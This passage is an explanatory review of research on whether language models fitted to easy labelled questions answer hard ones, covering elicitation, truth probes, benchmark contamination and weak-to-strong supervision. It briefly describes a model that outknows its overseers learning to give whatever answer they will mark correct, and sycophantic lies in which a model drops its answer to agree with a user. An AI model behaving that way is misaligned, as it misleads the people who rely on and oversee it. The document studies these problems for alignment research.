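# Whether easy-to-hard generalization extends to tasks beyond a model's knowledge

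## Easy-to-hard generalization and the limits of a model's knowledge

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a language model answers hard test questions after being fitted only to easy ones. It matters in AI safety because people can check answers to easy questions but often not to hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) prompted Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model, with ten third-grade science questions and their answers, then asked it college questions in science and mathematics. It did almost as well as when they prompted it with ten college questions instead.

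Now suppose a model is asked for the word for "salt" in an unwritten language that a linguist recorded last month. No number of easy questions about French vocabulary will supply the word. Most people would fail both this question and the college chemistry questions, so both count as hard. But they are hard for different reasons, and success on college chemistry is not obviously evidence about how a model will do on questions like this one.

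A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which its developers adjust billions of internal weights until the model predicts the next word of an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. With in-context learning, the user puts a few worked examples in the prompt and the model continues the pattern, with no change to its weights. To train a linear probe, researchers record the numbers inside the network as it processes a question together with a candidate answer, then fit a weighted sum of those numbers that scores right answers above wrong ones. This also leaves the model unchanged. Hase and colleagues tried all three methods with very little data, using eight or ten examples in the prompt and 160 for fine-tuning and probes. Third-grade questions contain no college chemistry, so a model that answers college chemistry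 questions after seeing ten of them must have learned the chemistry elsewhere.

The hope that easy labels might suffice comes from work on scalable oversight, the problem of giving a model good training signals on work that people cannot easily judge. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists three problems with labels at the frontier of human knowledge: experts disagree about the right answer, overseers make systematic mistakes, and expert labour and experiments are expensive. It describes systematic mistakes as the worst case. A model that knows more than its overseers could learn to give whatever answer they will mark as correct. Labels on easy questions carry much less of this risk. If a model trained only on those labels also answers hard questions correctly, nobody has to label the hard ones.

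In *AI Safety Through Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, a set of talk slides, Hase concludes without hedging that if easy-to-hard generalization is good, there is no scalable oversight problem, because the solution is to train on easy data. The Allen Institute for AI, where several of the researchers worked, made a similar claim in its plain-language summary but limited it to "settings like these". Most of the disagreement is about which settings that phrase covers.

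### Hard for people and hard for models

"Easy" and "hard" here refer to how well people can label a question. Hase's slides describe easy questions as those a high-schooler can do and hard ones as those a PhD can do. The experiments used more modest cut-offs. Science questions for grades three to five were easy, and those for grade eight were hard. In a second set, high school questions were easy and college questions were hard. Arithmetic word problems were easy if they took two or three steps and hard if they took six to eleven. None of these definitions depends on a model, which makes sense because the aim is to imitate a person who can label the easy questions but not the hard ones.

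But a question that few people can label may be one that a model has met many times. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty from the models' side. They collected the public benchmark results of thousands of language models and applied item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the version they used, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

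P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

so that a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. They then sorted each dataset's questions into ten equal bins. A third-grade question about a rolling ball that gets a push in the direction of its motion landed in the hardest bin, and two models of about 70 billion parameters both got it wrong. A postgraduate question about high-power impulse magnetron sputtering, a way of laying down thin films, landed in the easiest bin, and both models got it right. The bins are relative to each dataset, so the sputtering question is easy only by the standard of other graduate-level questions. Still, the mismatch was general. The number of reasoning steps, for instance, correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 in one mathematics dataset and at −0.08 in another.

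These bins don't show what models know. A model of that size has surely processed many statements that a push speeds up a moving ball, and its error probably came from something in the wording or the answer options. Human difficulty still matters for models, since Hase and colleagues found that accuracy fell on harder questions by every measure they tried. Experimenters can pick questions by grade level and count how many models answer each one correctly. But easy-to-hard results are difficult to interpret, mainly because experimenters seldom know whether a particular model has the knowledge a particular answer requires.

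### What the model may lack

Questions fall into four cases according to what the model already has.

A test question has a *seen answer* if its answer, or a near copy of it, was in the pre-training data. The sputtering question could well have one, since a textbook description of the technique would contain the answer. Hase and colleagues concede that they could not verify that their test questions were absent from the models' training data.

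A *derivable answer* is one the model hasn't seen but that follows by familiar steps from facts and methods it has. In one test problem, John pays a driver $2 a mile to take him 30 miles to work and 30 miles back, five days a week for 50 weeks, plus a bonus of $150 a month. Each round trip costs $120, so 250 round trips cost $30,000, and the bonuses add $1,800, for a yearly total of $31,800. Llama-2-70b got this right with only two- and three-step example problems in its prompt. A model can solve this problem by multiplication and addition, without having seen John's commuting costs before.

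A *new combination* is a task whose parts the model knows but has not seen combined in the required way. Answering "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", the title question of a well-known trivia dataset, requires knowing when Aristotle lived and when laptops existed, and few texts mention the two together. This is a mild example, because comparing two dates is routine and the answer could fairly be called derivable. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) provides a clearer one. Training on simpler planning problems improved performance on more complex ones under nearly every training method compared, but moving a procedure from one representation to another brought almost no gain, or a loss. Current models seem to handle more steps of a familiar kind much more easily than a familiar procedure in an unfamiliar form.

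A task involves *missing knowledge* when it requires a fact, rule or method that is in neither the model nor the prompt. The word for "salt" is an example, because a model cannot work out an arbitrary word from an unrecorded language by reasoning. Once the linguist pastes her word list into the prompt, the knowledge is no longer missing, and the model only has to find the entry. Unsolved problems do not always involve missing knowledge. An open conjecture in mathematics may follow from axioms and methods that every mathematician knows, in which case it is a derivable answer or a new combination that nobody has found yet.

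Some questions fit none of the four because they have no determinate answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed solutions to grade-school mathematics problems with normative political claims. They wanted a good method to give correct solutions a high truth score, incorrect ones a low score, and the political claims something in between. They call such items impossible tasks, and they also use the term for conceptual research questions that the model does not know enough to answer. The grouping suits their purpose because a confident verdict is unwelcome in both cases. The two need to be separated here because more knowledge might settle the research questions, while people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about a purely normative claim.

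### Stating, using and encoding

The lines between these cases are blurred, partly because there is no settled account of what it means for a model to know something. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), a philosophical paper, finds no clear definition of the kind of knowledge language models might acquire, or of when to attribute it to them. In practice, people use "know" in at least three ways. A model can state a fact when asked. It can use a rule without stating it, much as native speakers follow grammatical rules they could not formulate. Or its weights can encode a fact that the model produces in some contexts but not in others.

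*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a model encodes a fact and whether it knows it. By the paper's definition, a model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like the one where it probably learned it, such as the original Wikipedia passage cut off just before the key name. It knows the fact only if it can answer each of four questions, which vary in wording and direction, correctly more than half the time. For example, a model may correctly name the Boardwalk club as the place where Oasis played its first gig, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Across 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning, so they failed to recall many facts they had encoded. Wikipedia is about the most favourable source for encoding, so the 95–98% figure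 is weak evidence about obscure specialist material.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on a model's internal activations to rank right answers above wrong ones, and compared its rankings with those based on the model's output probabilities. Across three open models, the internal ranking was better by an average relative gap of 40%. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The model encodes these answers even though its outputs suggest it lacks them. If training on easy examples led the model to produce such an answer, an observer who saw only the outputs could easily mistake the result for extrapolation.

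The line between missing knowledge and derivable answers is also unclear. Calderon and colleagues found some facts that a model could not reproduce in context but got right after reasoning. The model may have inferred them from other facts or made an educated guess, or the encoding test may have missed them. The line also varies between models. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) studied fine-tuning on the identifiers of terms in a medical vocabulary and found that the same term could be latent in one model and unknown in another. Whether knowledge is missing therefore depends on both the question and the model, so no list of questions can be out of reach for models in general.

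### Elicitation and teaching

Elicitation means getting a model to use or report knowledge and skills it already has. Teaching means giving it new ones. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out why the two are easy to confuse: a latent capability and an absent one can produce the same score before training, and both elicitation and teaching can raise the score afterwards. They propose to count the information that training moves from the labels into the weights. Before the model trains on each example, one records its loss on that label (how badly it predicts it), subtracts the average loss of the finished model on fresh examples, and adds up the differences:

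EDL = Σᵢ [ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*) ].

Here ℓ is the loss on label yᵢ for question xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ are the weights just before training on that example, and θ* are the final weights. Very little data may be enough to elicit a capability the model already has, whereas the model has to learn a missing capability from the labels. The number of examples alone can't distinguish these cases, because a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule.

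Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, approach the same distinction through probabilities. Let p₀(y|x) be the pre-trained model's probability of giving response y to prompt x. If training rewards good responses but penalises drift from the original model, the best possible outcome is

q*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · e^(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where R is the reward, β the strength of the penalty, and Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Training of this kind multiplies what is already there. A response with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Real models give almost every string some minute probability, including, by accident, the right word for "salt", so strict zeros are not much use as a criterion. Li and Liu substitute "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within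 a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Elicitation raises probabilities inside that set, and creation, their word for what is here called teaching, enlarges it. The border then depends on the budget. An answer that turns up once in a thousand samples is within reach of a laboratory that draws ten thousand and out of reach of a user who draws one.

### The Supervision Gap Recovered

To compare easy training data with hard, Hase and colleagues use a ratio they call the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

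SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised).

All three terms are scores on hard test questions. "Easy" and "Hard" refer to the data the researchers fitted the model to, and "Unsupervised" to the model with no examples at all. The figures in Hase's slides are 89.7 after easy data, 89.9 after hard data and 83.1 without any, which gives

(89.7 − 83.1) / (89.9 − 83.1) = 6.6 / 6.8 = 97%.

A value of 100% means that easy data helped as much as hard data, and 0% means that it did not help. The ratio does not show how large the effect is. In this example, hard labels added only 6.8 points to the 83.1 the model scored without any examples. Where the model lacks the relevant knowledge, hard data may not help either, and the ratio's denominator is then almost zero.

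Hase and colleagues mostly found values between 70% and 100%. They think easy examples bring out what the model already knows; the aim, according to Hase's slides, is to elicit knowledge the model may have and "not teach something new". If so, the results give little reason to expect the method to work when the model lacks the knowledge. Sceptics object that the pre-training data had already shown the models human-level performance on these tasks, so the experiments cannot show what would happen on tasks no human can do. Kordi and colleagues doubt that the effect is dependable even on ordinary benchmarks, and find that it weakens as the gap in difficulty grows. Others argue that training on enough easy problems of the right kind can build abilities the model lacked. Researchers also disagree about how much of this generalization alignment needs, since a model that honestly reports what it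 knows, and admits what it does not, might be safe to rely on without extrapolating to facts it lacks.

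## The view that easy examples bring out what the model already knows

On this view, a language model knows more after pre-training than its answers show, and a few easy examples are enough to bring out much of the rest. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that easy data elicits "latent knowledge and skills", and does so about equally well whatever the difficulty of the question. Latent knowledge is information a model has but does not reliably state when asked. Third-grade questions, for example, show the model what sort of answer people want without teaching it any chemistry.

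There was probably too little data to teach the model a subject such as chemistry. A correct choice among four options conveys at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so the answers to ten multiple-choice questions convey at most 20 bits. In the fine-tuning runs, the model trained on 160 examples about three times each, with about twelve weight updates in total.

Arithmetic is an even clearer case. Llama-2-70b, an open model that Meta released in 2023, solved 4.8% of a set of grade-school word problems without examples and 56.2% with eight worked examples of mixed difficulty in its prompt. Eight examples cannot have taught the model to multiply. Some of the gain probably came just from seeing how to lay out a solution and where to put the final answer, which is a modest form of elicitation.

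### The experiments of 2024

Hase and colleagues used four public question sets. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions from American schools, for grades three to eight. They took the high school and college questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. StrategyQA, which includes the question about Aristotle's laptop, contains yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts. GSM8k contains arithmetic word problems, including the one about John's commute.

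They measured difficulty in seven ways, though no question set had annotations for all seven. Six of the measures describe the question from a person's point of view: its school grade, an expert's rating from one to three, the kind of thinking it requires (on a scale from remembering to evaluating), the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps in the solution. The seventh is how badly smaller models, of about seven billion parameters, predict the correct answer. This imitates a case where a weak judge cannot label questions that a stronger model might get right. The measures agreed poorly with one another, so a result that holds on all of them does not depend on a single definition of difficulty.

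For each measure, the researchers gave Llama-2-70b either easy examples or the same number of hard ones, and tested it only on hard questions. They repeated this with five random draws of examples. On the trivia and arithmetic questions, they let the model write out its reasoning before answering. The table gives the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) for eight or ten examples in the prompt, with 95% confidence intervals.

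| Question set | What made a question hard | Hard test questions | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 1,588 | 96% ± 10 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 1,588 | 98% ± 36 |
| ARC | Kind of thinking | 1,588 | 100% ± 20 |
| MMLU | College rather than high school | 603 | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA | Number of reasoning steps | 427 | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8k | Number of reasoning steps | 333 | 79% ± 60 |

The range of 70% to 100% that Hase and colleagues report summarizes the estimates in the last column, some of which are very uncertain. The interval for StrategyQA runs from below zero to above 160%. The p-value against an SGR of zero is 0.079 for both StrategyQA and MMLU, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05, although the paper's main text calls the results statistically significant. Easy data clearly recovered most of the gap on the school science questions. The other estimates are uncertain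 because SGR divides one small difference by another. Prompting raised accuracy on the MMLU questions as a whole only from 48% to 57%, so a difference of a couple of points can change the ratio a lot. When the researchers tested on questions of all difficulties, the intervals narrowed and the estimates rose to between 87% and 100%, but a test that includes easy questions is less informative about hard ones.

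Fine-tuning gave SGR values in the same range for ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA, though SGR seemed lower on the hardest arithmetic problems. Model size made little difference, and SGR on the college questions stayed near 100% for the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama-2. Hase (2024), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, took this as a sign that easy data would remain about as good as hard data in similar settings as models improved.

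The distance between training and test questions mattered more. Llama-2-70b recovered 97% of the gap on the college questions with high school examples, 74% with eighth-grade examples, and 57% with third-grade examples. The first drop could partly reflect a change of subject, because the eighth-grade questions came from ARC, which covers school science, while the college questions include mathematics and computer science. The second drop, of 17 points, occurred between two sets of ARC questions. The researchers concluded that generalization may begin to decline once training and test questions are far enough apart in difficulty. Kordi and colleagues, who later compared many more levels of difficulty, found generalization "often limited".

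Easy data could even beat hard data. If a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one, the same budget buys twice as many easy examples, and linear probes fitted to the larger easy set did better on hard questions than probes fitted to the hard set more often than not. Easy data also did better on the MMLU questions once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Such error rates are plausible, since experts score an estimated 72% at most on one set of difficult graduate-level science questions.

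Earlier results were less encouraging. BERT, a much smaller language model, did worse on commonsense questions after training on easy examples than after training on hard ones. Other neural networks had struggled to combine reasoning steps in unfamiliar ways. Hase and colleagues think Llama-2-70b behaved differently because it had learned much more in pre-training than those networks had. If they are right, the effect depends on the model already having relevant knowledge.

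Llama-2 and Mixtral both date from 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the full design on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The same questions would no longer work, because current models answer nearly all of the school science and arithmetic without any examples, which leaves hardly any gap to recover. The closest recent evidence comes from somewhat different training methods. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates its own answers and learns from a teacher model's assessment of them. Students trained only on grade-school word problems generally did worse than students trained on a mixture of difficulties, but so did students trained only on extremely hard problems. The result is therefore evidence against training on a narrow range of difficulty more than against training on easy data.

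### Why difficulty might not matter

Pre-training data contains textbooks and exam solutions, but also jokes, fiction and common mistakes. A model trained to predict all of it may be just as likely to continue a question with a wrong answer or another question as with the right answer. If the prompt contains ten questions, each followed by its correct answer, a correct answer becomes the natural continuation. Hase and colleagues suggest that fitting a model to such examples encourages it to base its answers on an internal representation of truthfulness, which should be the same across subjects and levels of difficulty. The examples would then work much like the instruction "answer truthfully", which people can convey with third-grade questions as well as with college ones.

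This explanation holds only if the model represents correctness in roughly the same way for easy and hard questions, and if the examples make its answers depend on that representation. The evidence for the first condition is much better than the evidence for the second.

Another possible explanation is that the examples merely show the model that it should pick one of four options. Hase and colleagues tested this with prompts that had the right format and almost no content. One question asked what we use to wash dishes and offered a broom, a shovel, soap and a hammer. ChatGPT wrote 50 such questions to match MMLU and 40 yes-or-no questions to match StrategyQA. The researchers tried them on Llama-2-70b and Mixtral-8x7B, this time without letting the models write out any reasoning. Examples in the same format did not all work equally well, as they should have if only the format mattered. In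 three of four comparisons, the best set of examples beat the others by a statistically significant margin. Llama-2-70b gained nothing on hard StrategyQA questions from hard examples, even though these had the right format.

That is good evidence that format doesn't explain the whole gain, though it leaves open how much format does explain. It is also a small problem for the explanation it was meant to defend. If examples conveyed only the instruction to answer truthfully, whatever their difficulty, then questions about washing dishes should have worked as well as any others, since "soap" is a true answer. The difficulty of the examples did affect accuracy, so they must convey something more, perhaps the subject of the test or the kind of reasoning it requires.

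### Truth probes on questions harder than their training data

A truth probe is a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones. If a model represents truth the same way at every level of difficulty, a probe fitted to easy statements should also work on hard ones. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

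Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this view on models that could give the right answers but did not always do so. They fine-tuned open models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". With "Bob" in the prompt, a model trained on addition accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, and a model trained on capitals treats a region's most populous city as its capital. They made 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve tasks.

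The researchers then fitted probes using only the easiest quarter of the questions, in Alice's context, and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. These questions were harder than any the probe had trained on, and the model's own answers to them were often wrong. The best type of probe reached an AUROC of 0.79. As a floor, the researchers used a probe that they had trained to predict Bob's answers, which scored 0.53 on the truth. As a ceiling, they used a probe that they had trained on correct labels in Alice's context, which scored 0.87. The share of the gap recovered is

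(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76,

or 75% from the unrounded figures. The ratio resembles SGR, but its floor is a probe for wrong answers where SGR uses a model without examples, so the two percentages are not comparable.

Recovery was 92% for judging whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere and 88% for multiplication, but only 40% for a set of science questions, the task most like the ones Hase and colleagues used. For capitals and the authorship of books, the recovery ratio was negative and means little, because floor and ceiling were close together. The choice of layer also mattered. Alice's labels fit two rules equally well, "the correct answer" and "the answer this model will give". Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

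These models are a favourable case for elicitation because the researchers had trained them on correct answers in Alice's context, and so had good reason to think the models had the knowledge. They found that labels on easy questions can be used to uncover knowledge a model has, even where the model answers wrongly. This does not show what the same probe would output on questions the model knows nothing about.

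Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, used ordinary models. They fitted probes to simple statements about topics such as cities, animals, inventors and chemical symbols, using Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on MMLU exam questions and TriviaQA trivia questions. The probes carried over to both. They did somewhat better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU questions, which parallels the finding that easy examples can be as good as hard ones. In a practical test, the model's sampled answers to trivia questions were right 55% of the time. The probe accepted 80% of these answers, and 64% of the accepted ones were right. These figures imply that about four in five of the rejected answers were wrong, and that the probe accepted nearly two-thirds of all the wrong answers.

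Bao and colleagues found that probes generalized better in more capable models. When trained on affirmative statements and tested on negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), the probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Success only required an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, but the trend still fits the view that better models have more knowledge to bring out.

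### Where truth probes stop working

The transfer is much weaker when the model has to compute something before it can judge a statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, kept the required knowledge fixed and increased the number of steps. Their easiest statements had the form "The city of Paris is in France". Harder ones required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, barely above chance. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82 on them, so the activations contained usable information about the right answer that the two-city probe failed to capture.

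Arithmetic followed the same pattern. Probes trained on equations with one operation did much worse on equations with two, and worse again on equations with three. The tests covered only models with two to nine billion parameters, and the harder statements were also longer, which may account for part of the decline. *No Answer Needed* (2025) found something similar with a different kind of probe that predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. Trained on as few as 160 trivia questions, the probe also worked on other factual questions, but on the math problems in GSM8k it stayed near chance however much trivia it was trained on.

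This seems to conflict with the results of Hase and colleagues, whose easy examples did help with long arithmetic problems. The difference may be partly that they let the model write out its reasoning. Each written step requires only a short computation, and the model can reuse the intermediate results it has written. Poulis and colleagues took a single reading at the end of the statement, when the model had written nothing. Easy examples could therefore help with a long calculation by getting the model to work step by step, even if no single marker of truth covers the whole problem.

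Familiar wording also matters. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, rewrote true and false statements with typos, in translation, and in the inverted word order of the Star Wars character Yoda. The less a statement resembled the model's pre-training text, the less clearly the model's activations separated true from false. This held even for exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. The researchers trained a new probe on each rewritten set, so the decline came from the activations rather than from a probe trained on different wording. A truth signal might therefore hold up on harder questions and still weaken on unfamiliar text. Hard specialist questions are often unusually worded, and experiments on well-known exam questions would not reveal this weakness.

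The most direct evidence about the proposed mechanism comes from a later study that Hase co-wrote, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). The study tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, which supports the idea of a general representation. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together, including these lies, did well on all of them. A general direction therefore exists in the activations, but probes trained on one kind of example don't reliably find it.

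They also pushed the model's activations along these directions to see whether its answers changed. Pushing along a direction specific to one subject made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. They infer that the general direction may play no causal part in making answers truthful. This is a problem for the second half of the explanation, that easy examples help by making answers depend on a general sense of truth. Easy examples might instead work through many narrower representations. Transfer from school science to college chemistry would then be less surprising than transfer to a subject unlike any in the examples.

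### What Hase and colleagues did not claim

Hase and colleagues do not conclude that they taught the models entirely new skills. They needed correct answers to grade the tests, so they could use only questions that people had already labelled reliably. They warn that the results may not carry over to questions that people cannot label with any amount of effort, such as unsolved scientific ones. They also could not rule out that the models had memorized answers, and the results for Qwen-72B, another open model, suggested that it had trained on StrategyQA. They recommend that future tests use questions that are private or that people wrote after the model's training data was collected.

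In his slides, Hase responds to a related objection, that the test should use questions the training data does not teach, since that would be true generalization. He replies that the aim is to "elicit knowledge we suspect the model may know, without knowing it ourselves". He also says that he and his colleagues could not have labelled the MMLU questions themselves. So for them, the experiment was a fair imitation of the problem they were studying, because they could write good labels for the easy questions and the model could answer questions that they could not.

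The reply is reasonable for some purposes. Someone who wants a model to report medical or legal information from its training data doesn't need it to go beyond that data, and a memorized answer is still useful to a person who doesn't know it. Alignment may require more. But the reply also narrows what the experiments are evidence for. The researchers couldn't answer the college questions, but other people had already written down the answers. Bao and colleagues point out a difficulty that arises when nobody has. Models learn from human writing, so a truth probe probably tracks the overlap between what is true and what people widely accept. The two almost always agree on easy questions, so easy labels can't show which of them the probe has found. They might differ on questions where a model has better information than the people who wrote its training data.

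### What the explanation predicts for each kind of question

Easy examples should work best on questions whose answers the model saw in training, because it only has to reproduce something it has stored. The high and fairly precise values on school science fit this prediction. But they would look the same if the models had memorized those test questions, so they cannot show anything beyond memorization. If Haller and colleagues are right, success should also depend on how closely a question resembles the training text that contained the answer.

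When the answer can be derived, examples can prompt the model to work through the problem, but its success depends on how well it can already carry out the steps. Easy and hard examples should then help about equally, until the problems require calculations the model can't do reliably. The 79% estimate on arithmetic is compatible with this, though its interval is too wide to settle much. The probe results suggest that a model should do considerably better if it can write down its steps.

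The explanation makes no firm prediction for new combinations. A representation of truth can reflect whether a combination is true only once the model has put the parts together, and an instruction to be truthful doesn't show it how to do that. Easy examples may lead the model to combine the parts if it already can, but they should not help if it can't. StrategyQA is the closest of the four sets to this case because its questions involve several facts at once, and it has the lowest and least certain SGR. Hase and colleagues also cite earlier work in which GPT-3.5 struggled with simple mathematical problems that took more steps than those it had trained on.

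On this view, easy examples should not help when the model lacks the necessary knowledge. A model that had learned to follow the instruction to answer truthfully would say it did not know, but multiple-choice tests give no credit for that answer, and none of the four question sets did.

*MetaLint* (2025) suggests how much it helps to put a missing rule in the prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to find violations of coding rules that software can check easily, then tested it on rules whose violations are harder to detect. In the main experiment, each prompt described the rule. When they trained the model on the same 50,000 examples with only a general request to find problems in the code, it scored 0% on the hard rules. The scoring counted a problem only if it matched the rule under test, so a model that had not been told the rule had little chance. The model may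 also have read about some of these rules in pre-training, so this is an imperfect test of missing knowledge. But the researchers concluded that the transfer came from the rule descriptions and not from the amount of training data. The elicitation view would lead one to expect this, because easy examples can train a model to apply a rule it has been given but don't supply the rule itself.

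## The objection that pre-training had already shown the models the answers

If easy examples work by bringing out what a model already knows, the results depend on its pre-training data, which for these models included a great deal about the subjects of the tests. Some sceptics object that there was contamination, meaning that the test questions and their answers were in the data, so a model could recite them. Another objection is pre-training leakage, meaning that the data contained so much human-level work of the same kind that human-level performance was unusually easy to elicit, even on questions that were not in the data.

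If a chemistry lecturer writes a new exam question, no existing model can have read it, which rules out contamination. Leakage remains, because the models have read thousands of similar questions with worked answers. Leakage is the more serious worry for anyone who hopes to use easy labels on work that no human can do, since nobody has written worked answers for models to learn from.

### How many test questions were on the web

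In *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) looked for the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that makes up much of the pre-training data for many language models. They combined each question and its correct answer into one statement, searched the web for it, and checked whether Common Crawl included the matching page. A match had to contain most of the statement's words in much the same order.

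They found 28.7% of the test questions in the harder portion of ARC, and 29.1% of those in MMLU, on web pages from October 2020 to October 2023. The page usually also contained the correct answer, which was the case for 24.1% of all the ARC questions and 24.3% of all the MMLU questions. MMLU's creators had published a list of web pages for developers to leave out of training data, but it covered only 1.5% of the overlapping cases.

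These percentages are too high for Llama-2, the model used for most of the easy-to-hard results, because its developers collected their web data earlier. Li and colleagues flagged 8.7% of MMLU for 2017 to 2020, while Llama-2's developers had reported 11%.

Overlap was associated with higher scores on ARC but hardly at all on MMLU. Llama-2-70b answered 45.6% of the clean ARC questions correctly and 56.3% of the overlapping ones. On MMLU it scored 67.6% on clean questions and 66.7% on overlapping ones, or 70.9% on the overlapping questions whose answers were also on the page. Of the 15 models compared, 12 did better on the overlapping questions in ARC and only three did in MMLU.

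The ARC difference is weaker evidence than it looks. The accuracies reported for Llama-2-70b and the six other Llama base models (the versions without chat training) all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 87, so their overlapping set probably had about 87 questions. In a set that small, chance could almost explain a gap of 11 points. Questions that many websites reproduce may also be easier, because they tend to concern commonly taught facts.

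Suppose, though, that memorization caused the whole difference. About 7.4% of the ARC questions overlapped (87 of 1,172), so memorization would have raised Llama-2-70b's total ARC score by

0.074 × 10.7 ≈ 0.8 points.

For MMLU, the same calculation with the larger of the two gaps gives 0.087 × 3.3 ≈ 0.3 points. Hase and colleagues' prompts raised accuracy on the MMLU questions by nine points, so near-verbatim copies can explain very little of the gain.

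A search for matching text misses reworded questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, 2026) found that the training data of Olmo, an open language model, contained equivalents of 76% of the test problems in CodeForces and all of those in MBPP, two programming benchmarks. Fine-tuning on such equivalents at realistic rates raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points on other questions from the same benchmark, but the gains mostly did not carry over to similar benchmarks.

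This weakens the comparison between clean and overlapping questions. If reworded copies of some questions raise a model's score on the rest of the benchmark, they also raise its score on the clean questions, and the difference between the two sets understates the effect of the overlap. It is unclear how much this matters for school science, since the best figures concern programming. But the failure to transfer is a reason for caution about easy-to-hard experiments that train and test on questions from one benchmark, as many do.

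### Weak supervisors and strong students

Researchers raised the leakage objection about their own results. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied how people might supervise models much more capable than themselves. No such models existed to test, so they used a small language model in place of the people to supervise a large one.

They compared three models on each task. First they fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label a fresh set of examples, on which it made mistakes. This is the weak supervisor. They then fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. Finally they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, as an estimate of the best it could do. They call this third model's score the ceiling, and they define the performance gap recovered (PGR) as

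PGR = (Student − Supervisor) / (Ceiling − Supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of zero. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student does better than its supervisor.

PGR is similar to the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR), except that its baseline is another model's score. The labels also differ, because a weak supervisor labels questions of every difficulty and gets some wrong. The two problems are related because a supervisor will probably make more mistakes on hard questions.

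A student can outperform its supervisor even though training rewards it for reproducing the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues explain this with the elicitation view, in which the labels only need to indicate the intended task.

The experiments used pre-trained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The results varied widely by task.

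| Task | What the model had to predict | PGR after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Yes-or-no answers about ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when supervisor and student were closer in size |
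| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot replies a person preferred | Roughly 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Reward modelling, the prediction of human preferences, had the worst results. It is the task most like real alignment work, because developers use these predictions to train chatbots. Further training on the text of the chatbot conversations, without the preference labels, raised PGR on this task by about 10 to 20 points.

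On the language benchmarks, the researchers got much better results by encouraging the student to trust itself. They trained it to minimize

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_weak) + α · CE(f, f̂),

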